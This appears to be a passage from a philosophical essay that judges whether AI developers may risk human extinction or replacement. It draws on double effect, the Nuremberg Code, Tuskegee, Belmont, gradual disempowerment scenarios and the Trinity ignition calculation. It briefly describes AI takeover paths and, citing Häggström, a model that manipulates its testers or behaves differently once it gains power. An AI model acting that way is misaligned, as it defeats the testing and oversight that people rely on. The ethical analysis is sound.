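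Critics of double effect object that proportionality is vague, and that the doctrine's verdicts depend entirely on whatever principles tell us when a harm is justified. Version B supports their objection, since everything contentious about the release falls under the proportionality condition. Even if the release were proportionate, that would not establish consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, in discussing dying patients, that consent is not naturally part of weighing harms against benefits. A company could therefore meet all four conditions and still lack authorization.

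### Whether the board's aims make the release worse

Supporters of the doctrine still think that aiming at harm is wrong in a way that risking it is not. Anscombe (1961) argued in *War and Murder* that Christian ethics depends on this distinction. If people were as responsible for everything they foresee as for what they do, then someone who refused to commit a wicked act, knowing that an innocent person would die as a result, would be a murderer for refusing. No prohibition could then be absolute, and people could only weigh one evil against another. Someone who accepts an absolute prohibition on aiming at the death of the innocent can reject the board's plan in version A without first calculating how much better AI lives might be.

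Anscombe was just as severe about abuse of the doctrine. She complained that people treated intention as something they could produce at will, by "making a little speech to yourself" about what they meant to be doing. A servant could then hold the ladder for his criminal master and tell himself that he intended only to keep his job. She replied that people intend the means they choose. A board whose plan works by killing people therefore can't clear itself by recording in the minutes that its purpose was to advance intelligence.

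It can be hard to say exactly what someone intends as a means to their goal. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) discusses Philippa Foot's story of explorers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. They blow him up with dynamite and claim that they intended only to break his body into pieces, not to kill him. Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem about a bomber who attacks civilians but strictly needs them only to seem dead until the war ends. An AI developer's board could likewise say that it needed people only to stop using land and electricity, and that their deaths were incidental. Almost everyone would find this absurd, but philosophers have not agreed on a principle for how closely a harm must be connected to a plan to count as intended.

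Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem. In his version, a choice is harder to justify if the person making it means to affect people in a way that will in fact harm them, whether or not the harm is intended. Such choices involve an offensive presumption that the victims are available for one's purposes. This fits version C well, because the board has made all of humanity part of its plan for good government, and it makes no difference that the board wishes them well. The objection mostly doesn't apply to version B, because exposing people to extinction does nothing to help the board. But if the board released the system partly to learn how it behaves among the public, it would be using the public for its purposes too.

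Quinn's definition may cover too much. Fischer and colleagues imagine Jack, who is in a library and wants to ask Mary out, so he gets Sam to leave by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deceived Sam for his own purposes and Sam died as a result, but Jack hardly belongs in the same category as the bomber. This problem is less worrying for version C, where the board foresees and wants the loss that people would complain of.

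T. M. Scanlon rejects the whole approach. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he imagines a commander asking the Prime Minister whether a raid on a munitions plant is permissible, given that it will kill some civilians and probably weaken support for the war. It would be ridiculous for the Prime Minister to reply that this depends on which of those results the commander intends. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose examples Scanlon draws on, describes a doctor who dislikes a dying patient and enjoys giving him the painkiller that will end his life. If the patient wants the drug and nothing else will relieve the pain, the doctor may give it despite the bad motive.

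On this view, intentions bear on how someone reasoned, but whether the act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it. Scanlon thinks that bombing civilians to demoralize a country is wrong because their deaths are not a military objective that could justify the killing. The release in version A would be wrong for a similar reason, because a benefit to AI systems does not justify killing people, whatever the directors intend. In *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, a review of Scanlon's later book on the subject, Gibbard gives the reverse case of a tyrant who does what morality demands by sparing an innocent man from torture, but does it purely for the publicity, which earns him no credit.

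Scanlon's argument is persuasive if the facts about the release are fixed. A regulator reviewing a system with a known 10% risk should not approve it because the chief executive is sincere, or block an otherwise safe system because one director secretly hopes it will cause extinction. But in practice, a board that wants extinction will choose more dangerous designs, neglect safeguards and try again if the first attempt fails, so its aims are good evidence about the risk. Scanlon also accepts that intentions can matter when others cooperate on a false understanding of them, as when someone tells a friend their election strategy, not knowing that the friend plans to run for the same post. Employees and customers would have a similar complaint against a company that recruited them to help humanity while planning to replace it.

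These disagreements do little to excuse either board. Supporters of double effect condemn version A for its aim, and it is wrong under Scanlon's reasoning because it lacks justification. Neither view excuses the board in version B merely for hoping for the best.

### Welcoming extinction and risking it for profit

Suppose an essayist would be glad if AI replaced humanity but does nothing to bring this about. An executive dreads that outcome and thinks there is a 10% chance that releasing a new AI system will cause it, but releases the system anyway because the company stands to make a fortune. Only the executive has put anyone in danger, even though the essayist's wish is more disturbing.

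A wish can be a moral fault in itself. Anscombe's list of abuses includes the old doctrine that a man may rejoice at his parent's death so long as he is thinking of the inheritance. Still, the executive's dread is a weak defense, because it shows that the executive understood what other people stood to lose and preferred the money. The executive is the one who needs everyone else's permission, since nobody needs permission to hold an opinion.

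In *Work in progress*, Knutsson considers how people with unconventional views about extinction may permissibly act to affect its likelihood, and defends many moderate acts. Such a person may argue, for example, that space colonization should get less money and the prevention of violence more. Arguing about priorities in public leaves others free to disagree. The essayist's position would change completely if she took a job testing AI systems, found a fatal flaw and kept quiet. She would then be intentionally allowing extinction, and her wish would be her reason for doing so.

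### Whether developers would merely "let" it happen

Saying that developers "let" AI replace humanity makes them sound like bystanders. This matters because many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Others disagree. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who plans to do so but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. He concluded that the two behave equally badly. The distinction helps developers justify their choice only if Rachels is wrong and they can show that they are allowing the replacement rather than causing it.

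*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Foot's account, on which people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm when they fail to step in, or when they remove a barrier holding back a sequence already under way. Training and releasing a dangerous system starts a harmful sequence, and supplying the system with electricity and computers keeps that sequence going.

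A company might answer that the AI does the killing and that releasing it only removed a barrier, such as restrictions that kept it off the internet. Jeff McMahan's view partly supports this. He thinks that withdrawing protection merely allows harm if the person provided the protection and it either needs continuing effort or has not yet begun to work. A company's own containment measures could meet that test. But in one of McMahan's examples, a firefighter moves a net from under one person falling from a burning building to catch five others, and the firefighter didn't start the fire. A hangman who opens a trapdoor also removes a barrier, and nobody would say that he merely lets the prisoner die. McMahan's test may give the wrong answer if the hangman owns the trapdoor, which suggests that it is unreliable when the same person supplies both the danger and the protection, as an AI company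 does.

The system's independence complicates matters, since parents don't usually count as killers when their adult child kills someone. Fiona Woollard argues that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms society has yet to establish. Quinn's train example is closer to the commercial case. A passenger could stop the train before it hits someone tied to the tracks, but he lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn counts this as killing because the train is running on the passenger's behalf. A company that kept a dangerous system running for the revenue would be in much the same position.

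Two other excuses fail more clearly. One is that the chance of extinction was only 10%. But people can kill without making death certain. If someone slips small amounts of poison into a victim's meals and the victim dies, the poisoner killed him, even if he had a good chance of surviving. The other excuse is that a competitor would have released a similar system. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death while his colleague Hans stands ready to do the same at the same moment. Franz still kills the prisoner, and Hans's availability does not make this any less wrong. Similarly, a developer's rivals may affect what a refusal would achieve, but a developer that releases the system still does the resulting harm rather than merely allowing it.

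A company that learns of the danger only after release has a further duty. Suppose someone put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. Jason Hanna's discussion of such cases suggests that the poisoner must give the warning even if he could instead save five strangers from drowning, though a rescuer should ordinarily save five people rather than one. Likewise, a developer would have a stronger obligation to shut down its own system than to prevent a comparable disaster it had no part in.

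Quinn's reason for treating doing harm as worse than allowing it also bears on authorization. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a person's body is really his own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others. If others could kill him whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. A developer who kills people for a larger benefit treats their bodies as if they belonged to the community.

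### How small releases could add up to replacement

In all three versions of the board example, people could later point to a vote. Replacement might instead follow from thousands of decisions, none of them a decision to replace anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen even if AI improved only incrementally and no system ever tried to seize power.

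The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI becomes cheaper and better at most work, a firm that insists on human staff and close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Workers and employers, expecting this, invest less in human skills, which makes the next round of automation more attractive. Wages shrink, and people lose the influence they had as customers and strikers. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that have grown rich from AI can then use their money to shape laws and public opinion in favor of more AI.

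Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people comfortable but powerless, or end in extinction if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. The managers and officials involved might all have good reasons for their decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper that describes a similar erosion of control, attributes it to "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. It compares the result to a power grid, which a society can't switch off without immense harm.

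This course of events is possible but not established. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. People may also notice what is happening and vote, strike or legislate against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each of those remedies weakens as the others do. That seems plausible late in the process but much less so at the start, when people still hold most of the power. It is difficult to know how far along the process is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for people to notice before they have ceded their authority.

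The proportionality condition also fails if companies apply it to each small step alone. Suppose a developer makes twenty releases, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing extinction. The combined chance is about 9.5%, almost as high as in version B. A board that would be appalled by version B might approve all twenty, because each time the benefits look large and the added risk small. Due care would mean judging the whole series, including what competitors are likely to add to it.

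Nobody in this scenario intends to replace humanity, and at first many people may honestly not foresee it. They have less of an excuse once someone has described the danger to them. An executive who has read the warnings and continues is knowingly risking replacement, even if the executive's own share of the risk is small. But it is hard for anyone else to object in time, because there is no single decision to object to. No individual release seems important enough to put to the public, and by the time the combined effect is obvious, the public may no longer be able to refuse.

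## Experiments on people without their consent

People can refuse to take part in something dangerous only if somebody asks them first. Medicine has the most detailed rules on consent, most of them adopted after doctors had experimented on people who never agreed.

### The Nuremberg Code

In 1947 an American military tribunal was trying Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Several of the doctors argued that their work differed little from earlier American and German experiments, and that no international law separated legal experiments from illegal ones. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Doctors Trial*, this worried two American doctors working with the prosecution. One of them, Leo Alexander, submitted a memorandum with six points that defined legitimate research. The judges revised these into ten and included them in their verdict that August.

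As the US government later printed it, the first point of *The Nuremberg Code* (1949) makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Subjects must be legally able to consent and free from force, deceit and pressure. They must also know enough to make an informed decision, including the hazards they can reasonably expect. Everyone who starts, directs or helps run the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of their consent.

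Point 5 of the Nuremberg Code forbids an experiment when there is reason in advance to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the physicians running it also serve as subjects. Point 9 lets subjects end the experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. Point 10 requires the scientist in charge to be ready to stop the experiment at any stage if they have probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill a subject.

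*The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996), a reappraisal in the medical journal JAMA, argues that the judges intended these rules to cover ordinary research in medical institutions as well as Nazi crimes. When the judges issued the code, the US government was running a study that broke the first rule, and it continued the study for another 25 years.

### Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

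In 1932 the US Public Health Service began recording the natural course of syphilis in Black men in Macon County, Alabama. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* lists 600 men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and gave them free meals, medical exams and burial insurance. From about 1943 doctors increasingly had penicillin and preferred it for treating syphilis, but the researchers didn't offer it to the men.

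The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press exposed it. A government advisory panel called it "ethically unjustified" because the results were meager compared with the known risks to the men. A lawsuit led to a $10 million settlement in 1974, and President Clinton formally apologized in 1997.

The researchers in the Tuskegee study recruited men who already had syphilis, deceived them and let the disease run its course. They did not infect anyone deliberately, according to CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. Even if they only allowed harm, it is hard to see how that excuses what they did. The harm also spread outside the study, since some women caught syphilis from the untreated men.

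In July 1974 the National Research Act created a commission to identify the principles that research on people should follow. It produced the Belmont Report (1979), which the US health department still publishes. The first of the report's three principles is respect for persons, which means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. The second, beneficence, means doing no harm, and maximizing possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. The third, justice, concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission cited the Tuskegee syphilis study as an injustice because the researchers had used disadvantaged rural Black men to study a disease that also affects other people.

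In practice, respect for persons usually requires informed consent. The Belmont Report lists information, comprehension and voluntariness as the elements of consent, so a signature is not valid consent if the person didn't understand the risks or had no real choice.

### Whether releasing AI is an experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in a 1983 textbook, *Ethics in Engineering*, that engineering is a form of social experimentation and needs the informed consent of those it affects. The philosopher van de Poel developed the idea in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Society finds out some of the effects only by using it. A superintelligent system would certainly be experimental in this sense,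 since nobody has ever operated one, while a new bridge of a familiar design would not.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has applied the ethics of human experiments to advanced AI. In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (2013), he argued that research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems in any domain, was unethical because it could make humanity unnecessary and therefore liable to extinction. He proposed review boards, modeled on medical ones, on which AI experts would judge whether a project might lead to AGI. Funders or governments could then restrict or ban the project, possibly with an exception for safety work. In a September 2026 interview on The Great Simplification, he said he wanted a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He compared building it to gain-of-function research,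 which gives viruses new and possibly more dangerous abilities.

Yampolskiy's argument about consent is more radical than his proposal for review boards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, he argued that people can validly consent only to what they understand, and that nobody can validly consent to building a superintelligent system because nobody can explain or predict one. On this view, the experiment would be unethical even if everyone voted for it.

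People can knowingly consent to a risk that nobody fully understands. Volunteers for early drug trials do this when they agree to take substances whose effects aren't fully known. The Belmont Report suggests a standard of "the reasonable volunteer", someone who can decide whether to take part knowing that the procedure may not be fully understood. An adult who knew that an AI system might kill everyone, and that its developers couldn't say how likely this was, could still give meaningful consent. But the developers would have to be candid about their ignorance, and people would have to be free to refuse.

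A developer might answer that a product release is not an experiment. The Belmont Report defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, and it declines to make policy on "social experimentation". A company that releases a model mainly to earn money may have no hypothesis or control group. *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection of papers on technology as experiment, summarizes related worries. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on risk, distinguishes experiments that aim at knowledge from those that aim to guide action. Peter Kroes argues that scientific control loses its usual meaning when a whole society and its technology are under study.

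These are good reasons to use the word "experiment" carefully, but they do little to justify the developer's choice. Doctors need consent for ordinary treatment too, not only for experiments. If it is wrong to expose people to a serious danger without asking them, it is still wrong when nobody is trying to learn from it.

### Facebook's test on its users

A Facebook experiment showed how much can depend on whether a company calls something research. According to Discover, researchers altered the news feeds of unsuspecting users for one week in January 2012 to see whether emotions spread from person to person. Skepchick (2014) puts the number of users at 689,000. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones in their own posts.

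The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014 and caused an outcry. Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics, as Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts. Facebook's data policy did mention research, but only in a long list of internal uses. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), defended publishing the study but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that Facebook and the lead author apologized, and that the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

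The Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law center at Harvard, noted that US research rules generally cover work that contributes to general knowledge, so the same manipulation done purely for Facebook's own purposes would not have counted as regulated research. Facebook attracted criticism by publishing its results, but a company could avoid the rules by learning from its users in private, which is no better for the users.

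AI developers have already faced a similar complaint. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher released AI chatbots on the message board 4chan, where nine of them made 15,000 posts in 24 hours. Fortune (2022) reports that Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused him of "human experiments without informing users, without consent or oversight". People on 4chan could at least leave the board, and Facebook's users had opened accounts. But an AI system that might replace humanity would endanger people who had never used its developer's products, so the developer could not claim their consent through terms of service.

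### How the rules apply to the board's decision

The five board members in the earlier example ask nobody outside the company before they release their system, so all three versions of the decision break the first point of *The Nuremberg Code*. They can't rely on the exceptions for withholding information either. *The Belmont Report* lets researchers keep some details from subjects when disclosure would spoil the study, but only if the hidden risks are minimal.

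Point 5 clearly forbids version A, because that board expects people to die. It may not forbid version B, because a board that puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects people to survive, and its lawyers could argue that it had no reason to believe death "will occur". But point 7 requires protection against "even remote possibilities" of death, and 10% is not remote. Version C involves no deaths, so its board could hand over power and still satisfy points 5 and 7.

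All three boards know that nobody can recall the system, so they would break point 10, the duty to be ready to stop, on the day of the release, even if everything later went well. An ordinary chatbot might pass because its developer can withdraw it. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can also stop using it, but nobody can leave a world that a superintelligence governs permanently, so Version C conflicts with point 9 by design.

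Point 2 requires that an experiment yield benefits that people couldn't obtain by other means. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that narrow AI systems, such as one that only predicts how proteins fold, could cure diseases and bring the economic gains without general superintelligence. If he is right, the release in version B also fails this test. Developers would probably reply that a general system could find cures that no collection of narrow tools would, and nobody yet knows who is right.

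Medical rules fit technology imperfectly, because it can be hard to identify everyone affected and many risks are unknown. Van de Poel therefore compared three medical codes and derived 16 conditions for technology. They include containing risks, scaling up gradually, being able to stop, informing the people affected, letting them influence the experiment or withdraw, and reversing any harm or, failing that, compensating for it. He offers these as a framework for argument and accepts that stronger moral reasons can sometimes override a condition.

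Gradual scaling is the condition that AI companies could most plausibly claim to meet, since they test models internally and release them in steps. But Häggström (2025) notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that testers must have access to a model before anyone knows whether it is safe, and that a sufficiently persuasive model could manipulate them. Small tests also reveal little if the model behaves differently once it has more power.

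The condition about reversing or compensating for harm can't be met if humanity goes extinct, because there would be no survivors or heirs to compensate. The Tuskegee settlement, by contrast, paid $37,500 to each surviving man who had been in the syphilis group and $15,000 to the heirs of each who had died.

Van de Poel also thinks that thrilling but very unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that consume all matter on the planet, have distracted people from more important ethical problems in nanotechnology. Someone who considers AI extinction equally improbable could argue that it distracts from more important problems with AI. The boards in versions A and B can't make that argument, because they don't consider extinction improbable.

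### The objection that everyone would have a veto

Hansson has raised a serious difficulty with extending informed consent from the clinic to society. A patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation, but if a large project needs the consent of everyone it affects, a single refusal stops it for everybody, however great the benefits. Airports and power plants would become nearly impossible to build. Yet if the project can go ahead over people's objections, Hansson thinks the procedure should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

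Martin and Schinzinger tried to avoid the dilemma by letting a representative group consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. Van de Poel points out that they left it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would give each representative a veto, but accepting a majority would make some people accept a risk they refused.

Researchers sometimes study whole communities without asking each individual for consent. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* quotes two economists who give the example of Progresa, a Mexican welfare program with a randomized rollout. People in such studies may not know they are part of an experiment. The economists call the sacrifice of individual consent ethically questionable, so the practice is a weak precedent even for harmless programs and a much weaker one for dangerous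 programs.

Häggström accepts Hansson's point that medical consent doesn't suit engineering projects on this scale, but he thinks AI companies still need democratically legitimate collective consent. This is partly because even a successful transition to advanced AI would probably disrupt every sector of the labor market and transform society. He thinks such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025, he saw no sign of either. Van de Poel similarly includes approval by "democratically legitimized bodies" among his conditions.

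This is a good reply to a company that claims it needn't get anyone's consent because it can't ask everyone. But American voters can't consent for people in Kenya or Japan, who would face the same danger. A majority could also vote to risk the lives of a minority. Van de Poel tries to protect minorities by giving them influence over the experiment and a chance to withdraw, but they can't withdraw if the danger is extinction.

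Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, raises much the same problem, because nobody can opt out of its effects. *Consenting to Geoengineering*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, discusses this problem. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to releasing superhuman AI, because either could have enormous effects on virtually everyone. One difference is that governments could at least try to end a climate intervention that went badly, though stopping suddenly might be dangerous too.

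The veto objection is strongest for projects that affect many people slightly. It would be absurd to let one resident block a hospital because of traffic noise, but less absurd for someone to claim a veto over being killed. A person could accept Hansson's argument about airports and still claim that narrower veto. However, airports also carry a tiny risk of killing people on the ground who never agreed to it, so even the narrower veto can't apply to every risk of death, however small.

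### Developers who share the danger

If AI caused human extinction, its developers would die too, so they may seem to fall under the exception in point 5 for physicians who are subjects in their own experiments.

The exception is narrow. The judges qualified it with "perhaps", and it relaxes only the ban on experiments expected to cause death or disabling injury. It doesn't relax the requirement of consent in point 1, so a doctor who takes an untested drug still can't give it to people who haven't agreed to take it. A developer could use the exception properly only by confining the danger to itself and other volunteers, which isn't possible with a system that might replace humanity.

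Häggström opens his essay with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver would die too, but he still asks the passengers first. Most people would think it outrageous if he didn't.

Sharing the danger does give developers a reason to be careful. In his interview with The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy mentioned a letter in which about 1,200 workers at leading AI companies asked the US government to help them slow down. He thought they might be realizing that they would not benefit from something that kills everyone. But developers and the public don't have the same amount to gain or lose. A founder might gain a vast fortune if the gamble succeeds, while a child in a poor country might gain little and has more years of life to lose. And the board in version A wants humans to die out, so the prospect of dying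 may not deter its members at all.

### Emergencies and waived consent

Medicine also has an exception for patients who can't be asked in time. Since 1996, US rules have allowed researchers to test emergency treatments on people who can't consent, for example because their hearts have stopped. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must show that they couldn't practicably do the study without the exception. They must also consult the local community and publicize their plans and the risks beforehand. An independent board must approve the study, and a separate committee monitors the results.

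A developer could argue that humanity is in a similar position, since people would die waiting for cures while the developer explained the choice to all eight billion people. It could also argue that a rival is about to release a more dangerous system, and that only releasing a safer one immediately could prevent disaster.

The comparison with unconscious patients fails first because most adults are conscious and able to answer questions. Some have in effect answered already. According to Häggström, polls suggest that a silent majority in Western countries wants to slow the race toward superintelligence. Researchers with a waiver for unconscious patients could not use it on someone who was awake and refusing. Babies and young children can't consent, but the Belmont Report recommends seeking permission from others who will act in their interests, and researchers may not appoint themselves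 to that role.

Disease is urgent because more people die the longer a cure is delayed, but that doesn't make consultation impossible. Governments have always debated new medicines while people were dying of disease. A rival's imminent release of a dangerous system would be closer to a real emergency. Even then, the developer would need strong evidence that its own system would prevent the disaster, and it would have to explain why warning governments couldn't.

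The waiver also imposes duties that no AI company has fully accepted. A developer would need to announce the planned release and its dangers, consult the public in many countries, and obtain approval from an outside body with the power to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI still keep the final decision. Hospital researchers obtain approval before the first emergency patient arrives. AI developers have been predicting an emergency for years, so they have had time to seek approval too.

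## The Trinity test and the risk of igniting the atmosphere

Before AI, a small group of scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb, considered whether their work might kill everyone on Earth. Some of them feared that the explosion would start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't and, without asking the public, detonated the first bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in a test named Trinity.

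### The worry raised at Berkeley

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few leading theorists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. According to the traditional account, described in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023), they settled that question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb would use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei, which releases far more energy. Edward Teller, who was keen to build a hydrogen bomb, asked whether the same heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion heated the air enough to cause others, the reaction could spread around the world.

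Hans Bethe, a fusion expert who attended the meeting, described what followed in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They talked beside a lake in Michigan, where Compton was on vacation. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates this conversation to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's account better. Compton recalled that they wanted more experiments to confirm that the reaction couldn't run away. He later said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

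Bethe, meanwhile, calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found a runaway reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, this quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned. Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. According to Bethe, Compton saw neither set of calculations, which Bethe thought was why Compton remained worried.

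Whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere depended on how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy and how fast hot air would lose it. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* describes secret wartime radiation experiments at the University of Notre Dame that helped physicists estimate how the fireball would cool. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that, without those data, the physicists could not rule out ignition before the test.

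### The morning of the test

Shortly before the detonation, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. Bethe thought Fermi was trying to relieve the tension, but Emilio Segrè, another physicist at the site, was still worried. Segrè had asked his colleagues whether they were sure about the atmosphere, and they said they were. But he recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he thought they "can always make a slip".

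The bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the officials overseeing the project, had expected a quick flash, but white light seemed to fill the sky for seconds. He instantly thought that something had gone wrong, and that the burning of the atmosphere his companions had joked about minutes earlier "had actually occurred". Bethe said the idea never crossed his mind that morning. He was worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

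Conant's fright tells us nothing about the physics, but it does suggest that Bethe's certainty had not reached everyone in charge.

### How the calculation works

The best-known calculation is in Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, 13 months after the test, and the government kept it secret until the 1970s. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, and the wartime reasoning was probably similar, but LA-602 is still an imperfect guide to what the physicists knew at the time of the test.

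Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires enormous heat. In the most favorable case, two of them form a magnesium nucleus and a fast-moving helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The helium nucleus heats nearby nuclei by colliding with them, which could cause more fusion.

But the hot nuclei also heat the electrons around them, and hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes without heating the air nearby. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it to radiation.

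Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". At a safety factor of 3, the air loses energy three times as fast as fusion supplies it, so the reaction dies out. Below 1, the reaction could sustain itself.

Since nobody had measured the fusion rate, they deliberately chose assumptions that overstated the danger. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less. In one version of the calculation, they also assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched, however slowly they were moving. In a second, they allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart, which made fusion much rarer at lower temperatures.

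The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, a result they called "disquieting". Even there, fusion would have had to produce energy about 60% faster than they had assumed to keep up with the losses, and their assumptions were already pessimistic. 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees Celsius, thousands of times hotter than the center of the Sun. An actual bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

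A bomb would also have to heat enough air, because in a small volume too many of the fusion products would escape into the cold air before sharing their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered a sphere of air about 57 meters in radius. To heat it to 10 MeV, the bomb itself would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. Even then, the electrons would lose more energy to the passing light through Compton scattering. The three physicists wrote in their summary that this scattering would make a chain reaction in air "impossible".

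The report ended less confidently. They thought it unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, but mentioned a distant possibility that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters, they added, might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock to the Earth and radioactive contamination. They considered further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

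### The "three in a million" figure

Popular accounts often report that the Manhattan Project calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Buck gave about three in a million as the limit above which Compton would not have proceeded, and wrote that calculation then "proved the figures slightly less", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

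Later writers changed the number to about a tenth of Buck's. Horgan gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, and the historian James Hershberg, interviewed by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, puts them at three in ten million.

It isn't clear that Compton ever set such a limit. Nautilus points out that many of his quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. His remark about the Nazis also suggests that he would not have accepted any risk. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

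LA-602 supports Bethe in one respect. It compares rates of energy gain and loss, and nobody could derive a probability of three in a million from a ratio of 1.6. If Compton did give Buck such a figure, he was probably judging how far to trust the physicists.

Bethe may have overstated how settled the matter was in 1945. That October, Teller assured Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air. He said the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted the hydrogen bomb to look safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. But the historian Alex Wellerstein also suspects that Bethe played down the concern that lingered in 1945, and thinks Bethe was sick of the subject by the time he gave his interviews (comment published in Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).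 Most likely, the theorists had excellent reasons to expect no ignition, but some of them were not certain.

### Who knew about the danger

At most several dozen people seem to have discussed the danger before the test. Compton, Conant and the theorists knew of it, and word had spread among the scientists at the site. People in New Mexico didn't know that a test was coming or that anyone had wondered whether it would end the world.

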